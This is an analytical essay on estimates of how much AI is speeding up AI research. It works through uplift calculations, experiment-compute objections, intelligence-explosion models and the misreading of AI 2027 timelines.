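For a company's models to improve twice as fast, its researchers have to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

Her argument starts from effective compute, which grows through better algorithms and through more training compute. Suppose algorithms supply a share s of that growth. If total growth doubles while training compute keeps to its old pace, algorithms have to provide all of the extra growth as well as their original share:

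required speed-up in algorithmic progress = (1 + s) ÷ s

Algorithms must improve 3 times as fast if they supply half the growth, and 2.5 times as fast if they supply two thirds. Cotra widened this range to 2–3x to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate and AI's contribution.

To allow for the experiments that researchers have to wait for, Cotra used a simple version of the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard tool in economics, in which labour and experiment compute matter equally:

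algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on trend, labour has to rise by the square of the required speed-up. A range of 2–3x becomes 4–9x.

Cotra's last step accounts for improvements getting harder to find. Researchers who work faster use up the easy ones sooner, and each one after that takes more effort. Before AI helped much, hiring and more computing power offset this and kept progress steady. Human hiring hasn't sped up to match, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. She thought the uplift needed after several months of faster progress might be about 10x, but said that substantially more or less was plausible.

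To explain this 10x, Cotra asks the reader to imagine that each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, and thinks, reads and types at that pace. Greenblatt calls this serial labour acceleration. He separates it from parallel labour acceleration, the benefit of having more people of the same quality, which helps much less for the same multiple. A team of ten gets less than ten times as much done as one person, because they have to coordinate and some of the work can't be split.

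The exponents are guesses, although the algebra is sound. Greenblatt prefers 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, but finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, with either labour or compute having the larger exponent. The next table shows how much serial uplift would double overall progress under these assumptions, ignoring that ideas get harder to find.

| Share of growth from algorithms | Labour exponent 0.7 | Labour exponent 0.5 | Labour exponent 0.3 |
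|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 4.8x | 9x | 39x |
| Two thirds | 3.7x | 6.3x | 21x |

With Greenblatt's preferred values, in which algorithms supply two thirds of progress, doubling the overall pace of progress takes an uplift of 5.3x. He understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8x. Anthropic had claimed in the Mythos Preview system card that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x if the survey's 4x was the starting point. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this claim, and in his model 40x would make overall progress more than five times as fast. Only the least favourable combination of values in the table gives a figure as high as Anthropic's.

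The share s is also uncertain. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind estimates of software progress could change those estimates by close to an order of magnitude. If algorithms supply only a third of growth, Cotra's method requires algorithmic progress to speed up fourfold and labour sixteenfold. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the measured gain may come from better data, or from a handful of innovations that give larger gains as training runs grow. In the second case the gain depends partly on compute, so algorithms and compute can't be separated as cleanly as Cotra's method assumes.

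It is useful to run METR's own range through Greenblatt's model. The table takes AI's share of the acceleration as 80% throughout.

| METR's estimate of overall acceleration | Part due to AI | Serial uplift implied |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x (lowest analysis) | 1.08x | 1.2x |
| 1.4x (all developers included) | 1.32x | 2.0x |
| 1.9x (main analysis) | 1.72x | 3.8x |
| 2.9x (highest analysis) | 2.52x | 8.7x |

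METR's main result therefore gives a little under 4x, well below Cotra's 10x. Most of the difference comes from taking the 80% literally, giving labour a slightly higher weight, and leaving out the exhaustion of easy ideas. More importantly, the first and last rows show that the implied uplift ranges from almost nothing to nearly 9x depending on how the benchmark tasks are spaced, and the data can't determine which spacing is right.

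### The polls reporting 12x

Cotra was somewhat reassured that Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12x in October, close to her 10x. The figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people used emoji reactions to show how much the most capable internal model sped up their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The match is probably weaker evidence than it looks, because the employees and Cotra were most likely estimating different things. Greenblatt distinguishes serial acceleration from current work acceleration, which is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Someone who runs forty small analyses in a week with AI might have needed three months to do them by hand. Without AI, she would have run only the best four and finished in a week or two. She could accurately report a 12x speedup on her current work even though the value of that work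 had risen far less.

The wording may also push answers up. Tadepalli suspects that people who will say they are 12 times as productive would not say they are 1,100% more productive, though the two mean the same thing. An emoji poll is unlikely to be better evidence than an earlier Anthropic staff survey that METR (2026) reviewed in May. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size and to the framing and coarseness of the questions, and had found in its own research that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.

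Records of output don't rely on self-report, but they have other problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the figure to estimate researcher uplift from coding agents alone. He assumed that a line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025, and all of the several standard economic models he applied gave an uplift of more than 2x. Other METR staff disagree with his modelling, and his assumption about the code is generous, since AI can write long code as easily as short code. Still, his framework gives an uplift below 2x only if much of the new code is padding.

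### Did experiment compute grow too?

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute, the computing power researchers use for tests, stayed on trend, which Tadepalli thinks is very unlikely. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause but did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend multiplies overall progress by 1.24, even if uplift doesn't change.

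In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) also gives a reason to expect that experiment compute grew. When each researcher can produce more ideas worth testing, compute for tests becomes more valuable, so a sensible company would buy more or move some over from other uses. If the company raises experiment compute by the same factor as AI raises researchers' productivity, labour and compute contribute to the acceleration in proportion to their exponents, 55 to 45. AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration then falls from 80% to 44%.

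The effect on uplift is just as large. If both inputs are K times their trend levels, algorithmic progress is exactly K times as fast, because the exponents add up to 1. METR's 1.72x requires a K of only about 2.1, compared with 3.8 if experiment compute had not changed.

Tadepalli's case depends on Anthropic having been able to get extra computing power cheaply. It would have had to buy chips or take them from training runs and paying customers, and each further batch would probably have cost more than the last. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, he calculated that labour would deserve 80% of the credit only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Chips have been scarce enough that a steep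 rise in cost doesn't seem absurd. But some above-trend growth in compute seems much more likely than none, and the interviews support this. One researcher said that only ideas and compute now held them up, not code.

Tadepalli himself raised a possible reply on METR's behalf. The evaluators may have counted the extra experiments as an effect of AI, since the company would have had little use for the computing power without AI. That is a reasonable way to assign credit, and the 80% would still hold. But it would not support the 10x, because Cotra needs the uplift to labour with compute held on trend. Anthropic could resolve much of this question by publishing how its experiment compute has grown.

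### What researchers would give up for AI

Tadepalli's next objection is about what a large uplift would imply. He used the example of a 7x serial uplift, a figure he had used when he first explained METR's findings. In Greenblatt's model, a company would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute, or 98% of its researchers, than give up that uplift. The 98% figure follows if a 7x serial speed-up is worth as much as multiplying the staff by 49, the square of 7. Tadepalli doubted that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either comparison.

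OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's compute or headcount they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli reports that the median answer was 30% of compute or 40% of headcount. Under the same assumptions, both answers imply a serial uplift of about 1.3x. This agreement is reassuring because answers chosen at random would be unlikely to match. An uplift of 1.3x would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%, though Tadepalli expects the true speedup to be slightly higher.

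The trade-off question is better than asking for a multiple, because it makes people compare AI with things whose value they know. But the 1.3x measures only what newer models add over GPT-5.2, a capable model from late 2025. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.4 times as fast as they would be with no AI, the total is about 1.8x. METR's comparison starts before GPT-5.2, so the survey misses part of the improvement METR was measuring. Reasons unrelated to output may also make people reluctant to lose colleagues, which would lower the headcount answer. Finally, the survey was of OpenAI, which may get less out of its models than Anthropic does.

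Cotra would probably accept the implication that Tadepalli finds absurd. She wrote that Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much no matter how many people it hired. If no amount of hiring can match the speedup from AI, it is less surprising that the speedup is worth more than most of the existing staff. Her view is consistent, but Tadepalli's is more convincing here, because hers requires a very strong claim about a company whose AI still can't do the most important parts of training without people.

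### Google DeepMind's return

If AI uplift were now driving progress, the company with the best internal models should be pulling away from its rivals. Tadepalli argues that Google DeepMind has instead gained ground. Six months before he wrote, its best-known public model was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which he thought hopelessly outclassed by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. By November, its Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon were getting excellent benchmark results, while its own data on research automation looked closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic.

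This is weaker evidence than the survey, because a company can also catch up by spending more on computing power, copying what has worked elsewhere, or releasing a strong model sooner after finishing it. Google has more computing power than almost anyone, and Tadepalli concedes that a gap in internal models probably remains. DeepMind's recovery makes it hard to believe that a few months' lead in uplift already decides the race, but it could easily have happened even if uplift at Anthropic were 3x.

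### Evidence from outside Anthropic

METR has also measured uplift by experiment, with developers outside the AI companies. Its first study, using data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. A second study, begun in August 2025, produced the 1.04x to 1.2x that Kokotajlo weighed in his estimate. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer trusted that result. The study lost developers who refused to work without AI, and cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who took part. The researchers also could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once, who are probably the ones who gain most. The study is now best treated as evidence about ordinary developers using older tools, and it provides little evidence about Anthropic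 in late 2026.

We could measure coding speed reliably and still not know how much of the extra code becomes finished work. For example, if AI tripled the amount of code a team wrote but people still reviewed and tested it at the old pace, the team might release only slightly more than before.

### Choosing a range for present uplift

A forecaster first has to decide which kind of uplift to estimate. The most useful is the serial acceleration of researchers at the leading company, compared with having no AI or only very weak AI, because forecasting models require it as an input. The 12x from the polls, the eightfold increase in code and the 1.3x over GPT-5.2 each measure something else, so averaging them would give a meaningless number.

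She can then use the low and high estimates to set a range. At the low end, Greenblatt's 1.55x was a low-confidence guess about a model that Anthropic has since surpassed, and the OpenAI survey is hard to reconcile with much less than 1.5x once she includes GPT-5.2's contribution. At the high end, METR's main estimate is 3.8x if experiment compute stayed on trend and about 2.1x if it grew as fast as uplift, while its highest analysis gives nearly 9x. A median of about 3x with an 80% range of 1.5x to 8x would fit these estimates. Cotra's 10x belongs in the upper tail, and a forecaster who thinks that easy ideas are running out quickly should give it more probability.

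A candidate multiplier can be checked by calculating how much it would speed up overall progress. In Greenblatt's model, if experiment compute stays on trend, a 3x multiplier makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, and 12x makes it almost 3 times as fast. Someone who believes the polls therefore has to accept the top of METR's range or explain why the overall speedup is smaller than the model predicts. It would be circular to derive a multiplier from METR's 1.9 and then cite the same 1.9 as confirmation.

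The current uplift and the milestone uplift must be of the same kind. Kokotajlo's 2x and 20x were coding uplifts, which are somewhat higher than uplifts across all of a researcher's work. For instance, Greenblatt's guesses for Mythos Preview were 1.75x for research engineering and 1.55x overall. If the range of 1.5x to 8x referred to coding uplift, and Kokotajlo's other inputs stayed as they were in August, an Automated Coder would be 26 months away at 1.5x and 7 months away at 8x.

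## Modelling whether the speed-up feeds on itself

A forecaster can work out the current pace of progress from present uplift, but to date the later milestones she also has to decide how that pace will change as AI takes over more of the research. Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher is six years away at the pace without AI's help, and AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, as METR's estimate implies. The wait is about three and a half years if the pace stays there, but under two if it doubles every year.

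In an intelligence explosion, progress keeps accelerating because AI does the research that improves AI. Most of the debate is about whether this could happen through better software alone, on the chips a company already has.

### The AI Futures Model's three stages

The AI Futures Project models the whole path from today's systems to superintelligence with one set of formulas. Better software raises effective compute, which makes AI more useful in research, which leads to better software. The project divides the path into three stages because different parts of this loop matter at different times.

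In the coding stage, AI helps mainly by letting a company build and run its experiments sooner. The project overestimated this effect in the model behind *AI 2027*, where a permanent twofold uplift would double the growth rate of software for ever, as if improvements never got harder to find. In December 2025 the project announced later dates. About two years of the delay came from correcting this error and lowering the uplift expected from AI that still needs human programmers.

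The taste stage starts with the Automated Coder. By then, faster coding helps less and less because the company has limited computing power for experiments, and further gains have to come from choosing better experiments. Eli Lifland's median estimate is that a company's top researcher gets four times as much value from each experiment as its median researcher, so better taste could help a lot. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's research taste is at the start and how fast it improves.

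The project estimated the rate of improvement from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures, which is weak evidence about a skill so hard to measure. In August, Brendan Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. If that carries over to real research, the taste stage could be short. The useless evaluations that models designed for METR are a reason to doubt that it will, since designing evaluations is work without checkable answers.

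After full automation, the model's central question is whether a "taste-only singularity" can occur, in which better taste alone keeps shortening the time AI research uplift takes to double. With the model's median parameters in December 2025, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, so taste alone would not be enough. Doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model. Growth in computing power can make progress faster than taste alone would. Some simulated companies get from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in months, while others stall until they have more chips. In November, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate of the current acceleration, which moved the predicted arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher into 2027.

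The model leaves out automated chip design and production, and the effects of automating the wider economy. Mainly because of these omissions, in December 2025 Lifland put the probability of superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder at 60%, compared with the model's 43%. The model also assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, and the project describes the model's conversion of AI research skill into general ability as very rough. Halstead also worried about delays that extra labour cannot shorten. According to the AI Futures Project, in August he gave each simulation a 25% chance of having a minimum gap of six months between the Automated Coder and TED-AI.

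### The condition for acceleration

A much simpler model shows what the disagreement is about. Let S be the quality of AI software and L the amount of research labour, with experiment compute fixed:

growth rate of S ∝ L^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ reflects how much extra labour helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to share computing power. The exponent β reflects how much harder improvements are to find as software gets better. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so suppose L rises in proportion to S. Then:

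growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller. Each doubling of S multiplies the next doubling time by 2^(β−λ). If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would take only about 7.7 times as long as the first. If λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

Software can't keep doubling forever, so a finite target is more informative. Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold. If the first takes a month, all ten take about 6 months in the accelerating case, 10 months at a constant pace and 20 months in the slowing case. A forecaster who rejects an explosion could still expect a thousandfold improvement in under two years if the first doubling takes only a month.

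Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a version of this equation. Its median values amount to λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, so each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. The paper works with the ratio r = λ ÷ β, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. The median estimate is 1.2, which the paper reached by adjusting a historical figure several times.

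| Step in the estimate | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Past gains in training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Add the value of more capable AI, beyond cheaper AI | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after initial training | 4 |
| Remove growth in experiment compute | 3 |
| Remove growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns getting worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

Leaving out either upward adjustment would put the final figure for r below 1. Forethought therefore gives a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, and estimates about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. In its simulations, r also falls as software approaches the limits of what is possible. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to those limits, and progress then slows.

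The paper gives about a 60% chance that software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance for more than ten years. Much of this comes from an initial jump in the pace of software progress. Forethought assumes that full automation replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, and that software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The jump could be smaller, because less capable AIs will have made some of the easy improvements before full automation.

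AI research output can grow enormously without a software explosion, according to a model Thomas Kwa built for METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa left out research taste and let the automated share of AI research approach 100% without reaching it. Even with the most favourable values in his ranges, labour's contribution eventually rises no faster than S^0.23, while β is at least 0.3, so software can't sustain an acceleration by itself. Growing computing power and automation still bring the median date for 99% automation to 2032, and most simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times the original research output by 2035.

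Kwa built his model partly because the larger one depended so heavily on time horizons. In that model, changing one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project later came to prefer uplift, which addresses much of this concern. Kwa's own dates depend most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much automation each gain in capability brings, and the evidence on both is poor.

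### What METR's findings show about the loop

Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three links:

more capable AI → more research labour → more total research effort → more capable AI

Research effort here means labour and experiment compute combined. Any link in the loop can be weak, and METR's findings are more relevant to some links than to others.

He revised his view most on how capability translates into labour. Capability scores had risen by about two years' worth of progress, which he would have expected to add far less labour than METR's report implied. In the simple model, this would mean that L rises more than proportionally with S. If L rises as S^1.5, the exponent becomes 1.5λ − β, and with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, for example, progress holds steady instead of slowing.

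Davidson changed his mind less about whether labour can raise total effort when compute doesn't keep up. On 12 November, he wrote that a twofold speed-up without a compute bottleneck ruled out the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. Six days later, he said only that it counted against the most extreme view. The later wording is better because experiment compute may also have grown faster.

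He became slightly more optimistic about the link from effort to capability, because the part of the speed-up that METR did not attribute to AI suggested to him that the same effort now produced more progress. He also pointed out that anyone who doubts that AI supplied much extra labour has to explain the faster progress by a stronger return to effort, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up.

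That exception could be large. If Anthropic greatly increased its experiment compute, as Tadepalli thinks likely, neither link needs to be much stronger than Davidson used to believe. Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but could still go either way. He is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project appears to be. He still expects much faster progress once AI automates AI research, even if progress then stops accelerating.

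### Experiment compute

In the Cobb-Douglas formula that Cotra used, enough labour can make progress as fast as you like on a fixed stock of chips. Sceptics think this is unrealistic because researchers usually have to run an experiment to find out whether an idea works. Once they are using their computing power as well as they can, adding more researchers won't help much.

Economists can express this limit with a more general formula. If labour L and compute K matter equally, and both start at 1:

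pace of software progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ reflects how easily labour and compute can replace each other. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is negative, adding labour alone can raise progress only up to a limit. The next table holds compute fixed, applies no penalty for duplicated work, and includes a 900-fold increase in labour, Forethought's figure for full automation.

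| ρ | Pace with 4 times the labour | With 900 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0x | 30x | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 1.9x | 10x | 32x |
| −0.4 | 1.8x | 4.8x | 5.7x |
| −1 | 1.6x | 2.0x | 2x |

According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates for the rest of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI had used −0.4, a figure from American manufacturing, to argue that an explosion would end early.

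The rows differ little at four times the labour, so today's speed-up can't settle the matter. If software normally supplies between half and two thirds of progress and experiment compute stayed on trend, an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x in overall progress requires software to improve about 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast. That is above the ceiling for ρ = −1, so METR's central estimate counts against so severe a bottleneck. But a software speed-up of 2.1x takes about 4.4 times the labour at ρ = 0 and 6 times at ρ = −0.4, and the evidence on uplift is too imprecise to distinguish these two cases, of which only ρ = 0 allows an explosion.

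Forethought replies that the estimates describe what happens when a factory increases its workforce, perhaps up to twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands and also make it smarter and faster. It adds that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, so the same chips can run more of them. A sceptic can answer that the informative experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that running more small ones doesn't replace them. Forethought points out that the number of these large experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving.

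This last point is weaker than it looks, because although researchers had fewer near-frontier experiments, each was far larger than anything they had tried before. A company with a fixed stock of chips would not have that advantage. The argument about smarter workers is more persuasive. Eight AI researchers surveyed for the *AI 2027* work gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. If that is right, even a modest improvement in researcher quality would speed up progress more than the manufacturing figures suggest.

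Forethought settled on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited compute would do little to slow the early part of an explosion but could stop it later. Forethought gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would rise 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

### Algorithms that work only at larger scale

Some algorithms help more as the training run gets bigger. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is the main example. Its advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, can be measured as how many times more computing power an LSTM would need to match it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports experiments in which the advantage was about 6x for a tiny training run of 10^15 operations and 28x for one a hundred times larger. At the size used when researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, the estimated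 advantage was about 91x.

Past progress in algorithms is a doubtful guide to what would happen with fixed hardware, because much of it appears to have depended on larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper, estimated that training efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. It estimated that if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that would have come from the transformer. A literature review described by Epoch AI likewise found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate.

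Forethought already lowered its estimate of r from 3 to 1.7 to account for this problem. But that discount is based on image recognition and may be too small for language models.

The argument can also favour an explosion. If each increase in scale opens up a new set of useful algorithms, a company that automates research on an enormous stock of chips may find many that nobody could have used before. The past rate of discovery would then be a poor guide to what the company could find. Reinforcement learning, probably the source of the biggest recent gains, also matters a lot, but nobody has measured how its benefits change with scale. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident.

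For a forecaster, scale-dependent algorithms are a reason to widen the range of possible values for r more than to lower the median.

### Training time

A better training algorithm doesn't improve an AI's abilities until the company trains a model with it. If a training run takes three months, even researchers who think a hundred times as fast have to wait for it to finish. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began simulating the leading model's training run, which slowed the later stages of the modelled speed-up somewhat and made the fastest outcomes less likely.

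A company can use part of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If its software becomes four times as efficient, it can halve the length of a run and still have twice the effective compute. Forethought simulated this trade-off and still expected more than three years of progress to fit into one year. Training time is therefore a good objection to an explosion lasting days or weeks, but a much weaker objection to one lasting a year.

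### Data from fields outside AI research

A Superhuman AI Researcher could overcome all of these obstacles and still lack the data from other fields that TED-AI would need. Tadepalli finds this objection generally plausible, though he says he hasn't thought about it enough to join the debate. He is more confident that METR's report has no bearing on it, because METR studied only the automation of AI research. Someone who already believed that AI would stall before becoming generally expert has no reason to change their mind because of Anthropic's acceleration.

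The objection rests on how hard it is to check answers in some fields. In mathematics and programming, a model can propose answers, check them and train on the ones that work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is much riskier in areas such as strategic planning, where nobody can easily verify an answer and errors can build up from one generation of models to the next. An AI learning to run a hospital, for instance, might have to wait months to find out whether a decision was good, however fast it could think.

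The best reply is that people become experts with far less data than AI needs. Forethought roughly estimates that a person takes in a billion data points over thirty years, and guesses that human learning takes about a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to train an AI that could automate AI research. Much better learning methods therefore seem possible, and finding them is the kind of work a Superhuman AI Researcher would do. In December 2025, Kokotajlo suggested that a company might instead make up for inefficient learning by drawing on the experience of all its deployed systems at once.

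These replies make it plausible that the gap will close, but don't show that it will close in months. A more efficient learner still needs some experience of the field, and the company has to get access to that experience. Since the AI Futures Model converts research skill into general ability so roughly, forecasters who use it should consider adding a separate delay between SAR and TED-AI.

### What researchers and forecasters expected

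Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Sixteen interviews nonetheless included technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5.

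Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two of them said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both. This supports the AI Futures Project's decision to model research taste separately from coding.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers have watched the technology improve from the inside, but they are also more likely to have joined because they already believed in it, and some of the sceptics pointed out that the companies need to impress investors. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, so the counts show which arguments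 are common among people willing to discuss the subject, but not how common they are across the field.

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, people with excellent records on general questions. They asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Bengio and colleagues cite these figures as evidence of how little agreement there is.

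The two groups' forecasts were much closer when they were asked to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Much of the original disagreement may have been about how soon AI would become that capable rather than what would happen afterwards. The medians could easily have been different, because there were so few participants and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude.

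Both studies predate the November 2026 evidence. Field and colleagues held their interviews in August and September 2025, and METR published the forecasts that August. The forecasters might well give higher numbers today, but the deadline in their question is hard to meet. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, so effective compute would have to grow, on average, three times as fast in 2027 and 2028 as it did from 2018 to 2024. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is about twice a more recent baseline.

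## Turning estimates into a most likely year

The inputs to these models are uncertain, so a forecaster gives each one a range of plausible values instead of a single number. A computer picks a value at random from each range, calculates when the milestone would arrive, and repeats this thousands of times. If an Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2029 in 60% of the runs, the model's probability of arrival by then is 60%. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project did this separately for time horizon, uplift and revenue, then combined the results, weighting each method by how much its forecasters trusted it.

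A forecaster still has to account for what the model leaves out. To quote a single date, she also has to choose which feature of the distribution to report.

### Mode, median and mean

An AI milestone that hasn't been reached yet can't arrive before today, but it could be decades away. The probability that it arrives in a given year therefore usually rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly. The peak is the mode, or most likely year. The median is later because more than half of the probability lies after the peak. The mean, which is the average of all possible dates weighted by their probability, is later still because a few very late dates pull it up.

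The lognormal distribution is a simple curve with this shape. It assumes that the wait is as likely to be less than half the median as it is to be more than double the median. If m is the median wait and σ measures the uncertainty:

mode = m × e^(−σ²)

mean = m × e^(σ²/2)

chance of arrival within t years = Φ(ln(t ÷ m) ÷ σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which any spreadsheet can calculate. With a median of 5 years and a σ of 0.8, the mode is 5 × e^(−0.64), or about 2.6 years, and the mean is about 6.9 years. The chance of arrival within 3 years is about 26%, and the 80% range, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, is 1.8 to 13.9 years.

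A forecaster with this distribution could say that the AI will most likely arrive in about three years, that it has even odds of arriving within five years, or that it will probably (74%) not arrive within three. All three statements describe the same belief. The third year is more likely than any other, but its probability is only about 14%.

The peak comes early because the distribution spreads the later half of the probability over more years. There is a 31% chance that the wait is between 2.5 and 5 years, and the same chance that it is between 5 and 10. The first period is half as long, so a year in it is on average twice as likely.

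The next table keeps the median at 5 years and changes only the uncertainty.

| σ | Mode | Mean | Chance within 3 years | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.3 years | 5.4 years | 10% | 3.0 to 8.3 years |
| 0.8 | 2.6 years | 6.9 years | 26% | 1.8 to 13.9 years |
| 1.2 | 1.2 years | 10.3 years | 34% | 1.1 to 23.3 years |

The less sure a forecaster is, the earlier her most likely year, so someone who says "most likely next year" may sound confident but have very little idea of the date.

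Daniel Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for TED-AI was close to the middle row. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts his January median at December 2030, almost five years away. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought describes the rest of the distribution, which peaked in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its first half is therefore almost the same as the lognormal's, but its tail is longer, with a 10% chance that TED-AI would take more than about 25 years.

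Skewed distributions can also cause errors when a forecast has several stages. Suppose a milestone has two stages, each with a median of 2.5 years and a σ of 0.8. Adding the medians gives 5 years, but if the stages are independent, the median for the whole is about 5.7 years, because one stage can overrun by far more than the other can finish early. Running a model once with every input at its median can cause a similar error, so the AI Futures Project reports the date from that run separately from the median of all its simulations.

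### How readers misread *AI 2027*

Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, that the scenario's timeline was similar to lead author Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published. Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* to be the date by which its authors thought superhuman AI would probably exist.

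When the scenario came out in April 2025, co-author Scott Alexander explained the choice of year in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028, he wrote, but the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. The rest of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

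These details became less widely known than the title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In November 2025 the team added a note to the report's website saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

The confusion got worse when the AI Futures Project published its new model that winter. *The Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project replied that *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared its old mode with new medians or with the model's output for median inputs. Some had also credited Kokotajlo with a date that came from Lifland's inputs, which the project's website displayed by default. Kokotajlo's median did move later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but measuring from the old mode of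 2027 made the change look about a year bigger. The project accepted that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

Events in a detailed scenario tend to happen too fast, even when its authors have no motive to speed them up. Authors usually write down the most plausible next step, then the next, and leave out events that are unlikely at any given moment. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. An author who goes month by month will never include it, yet there is a 63% chance that it happens at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027.

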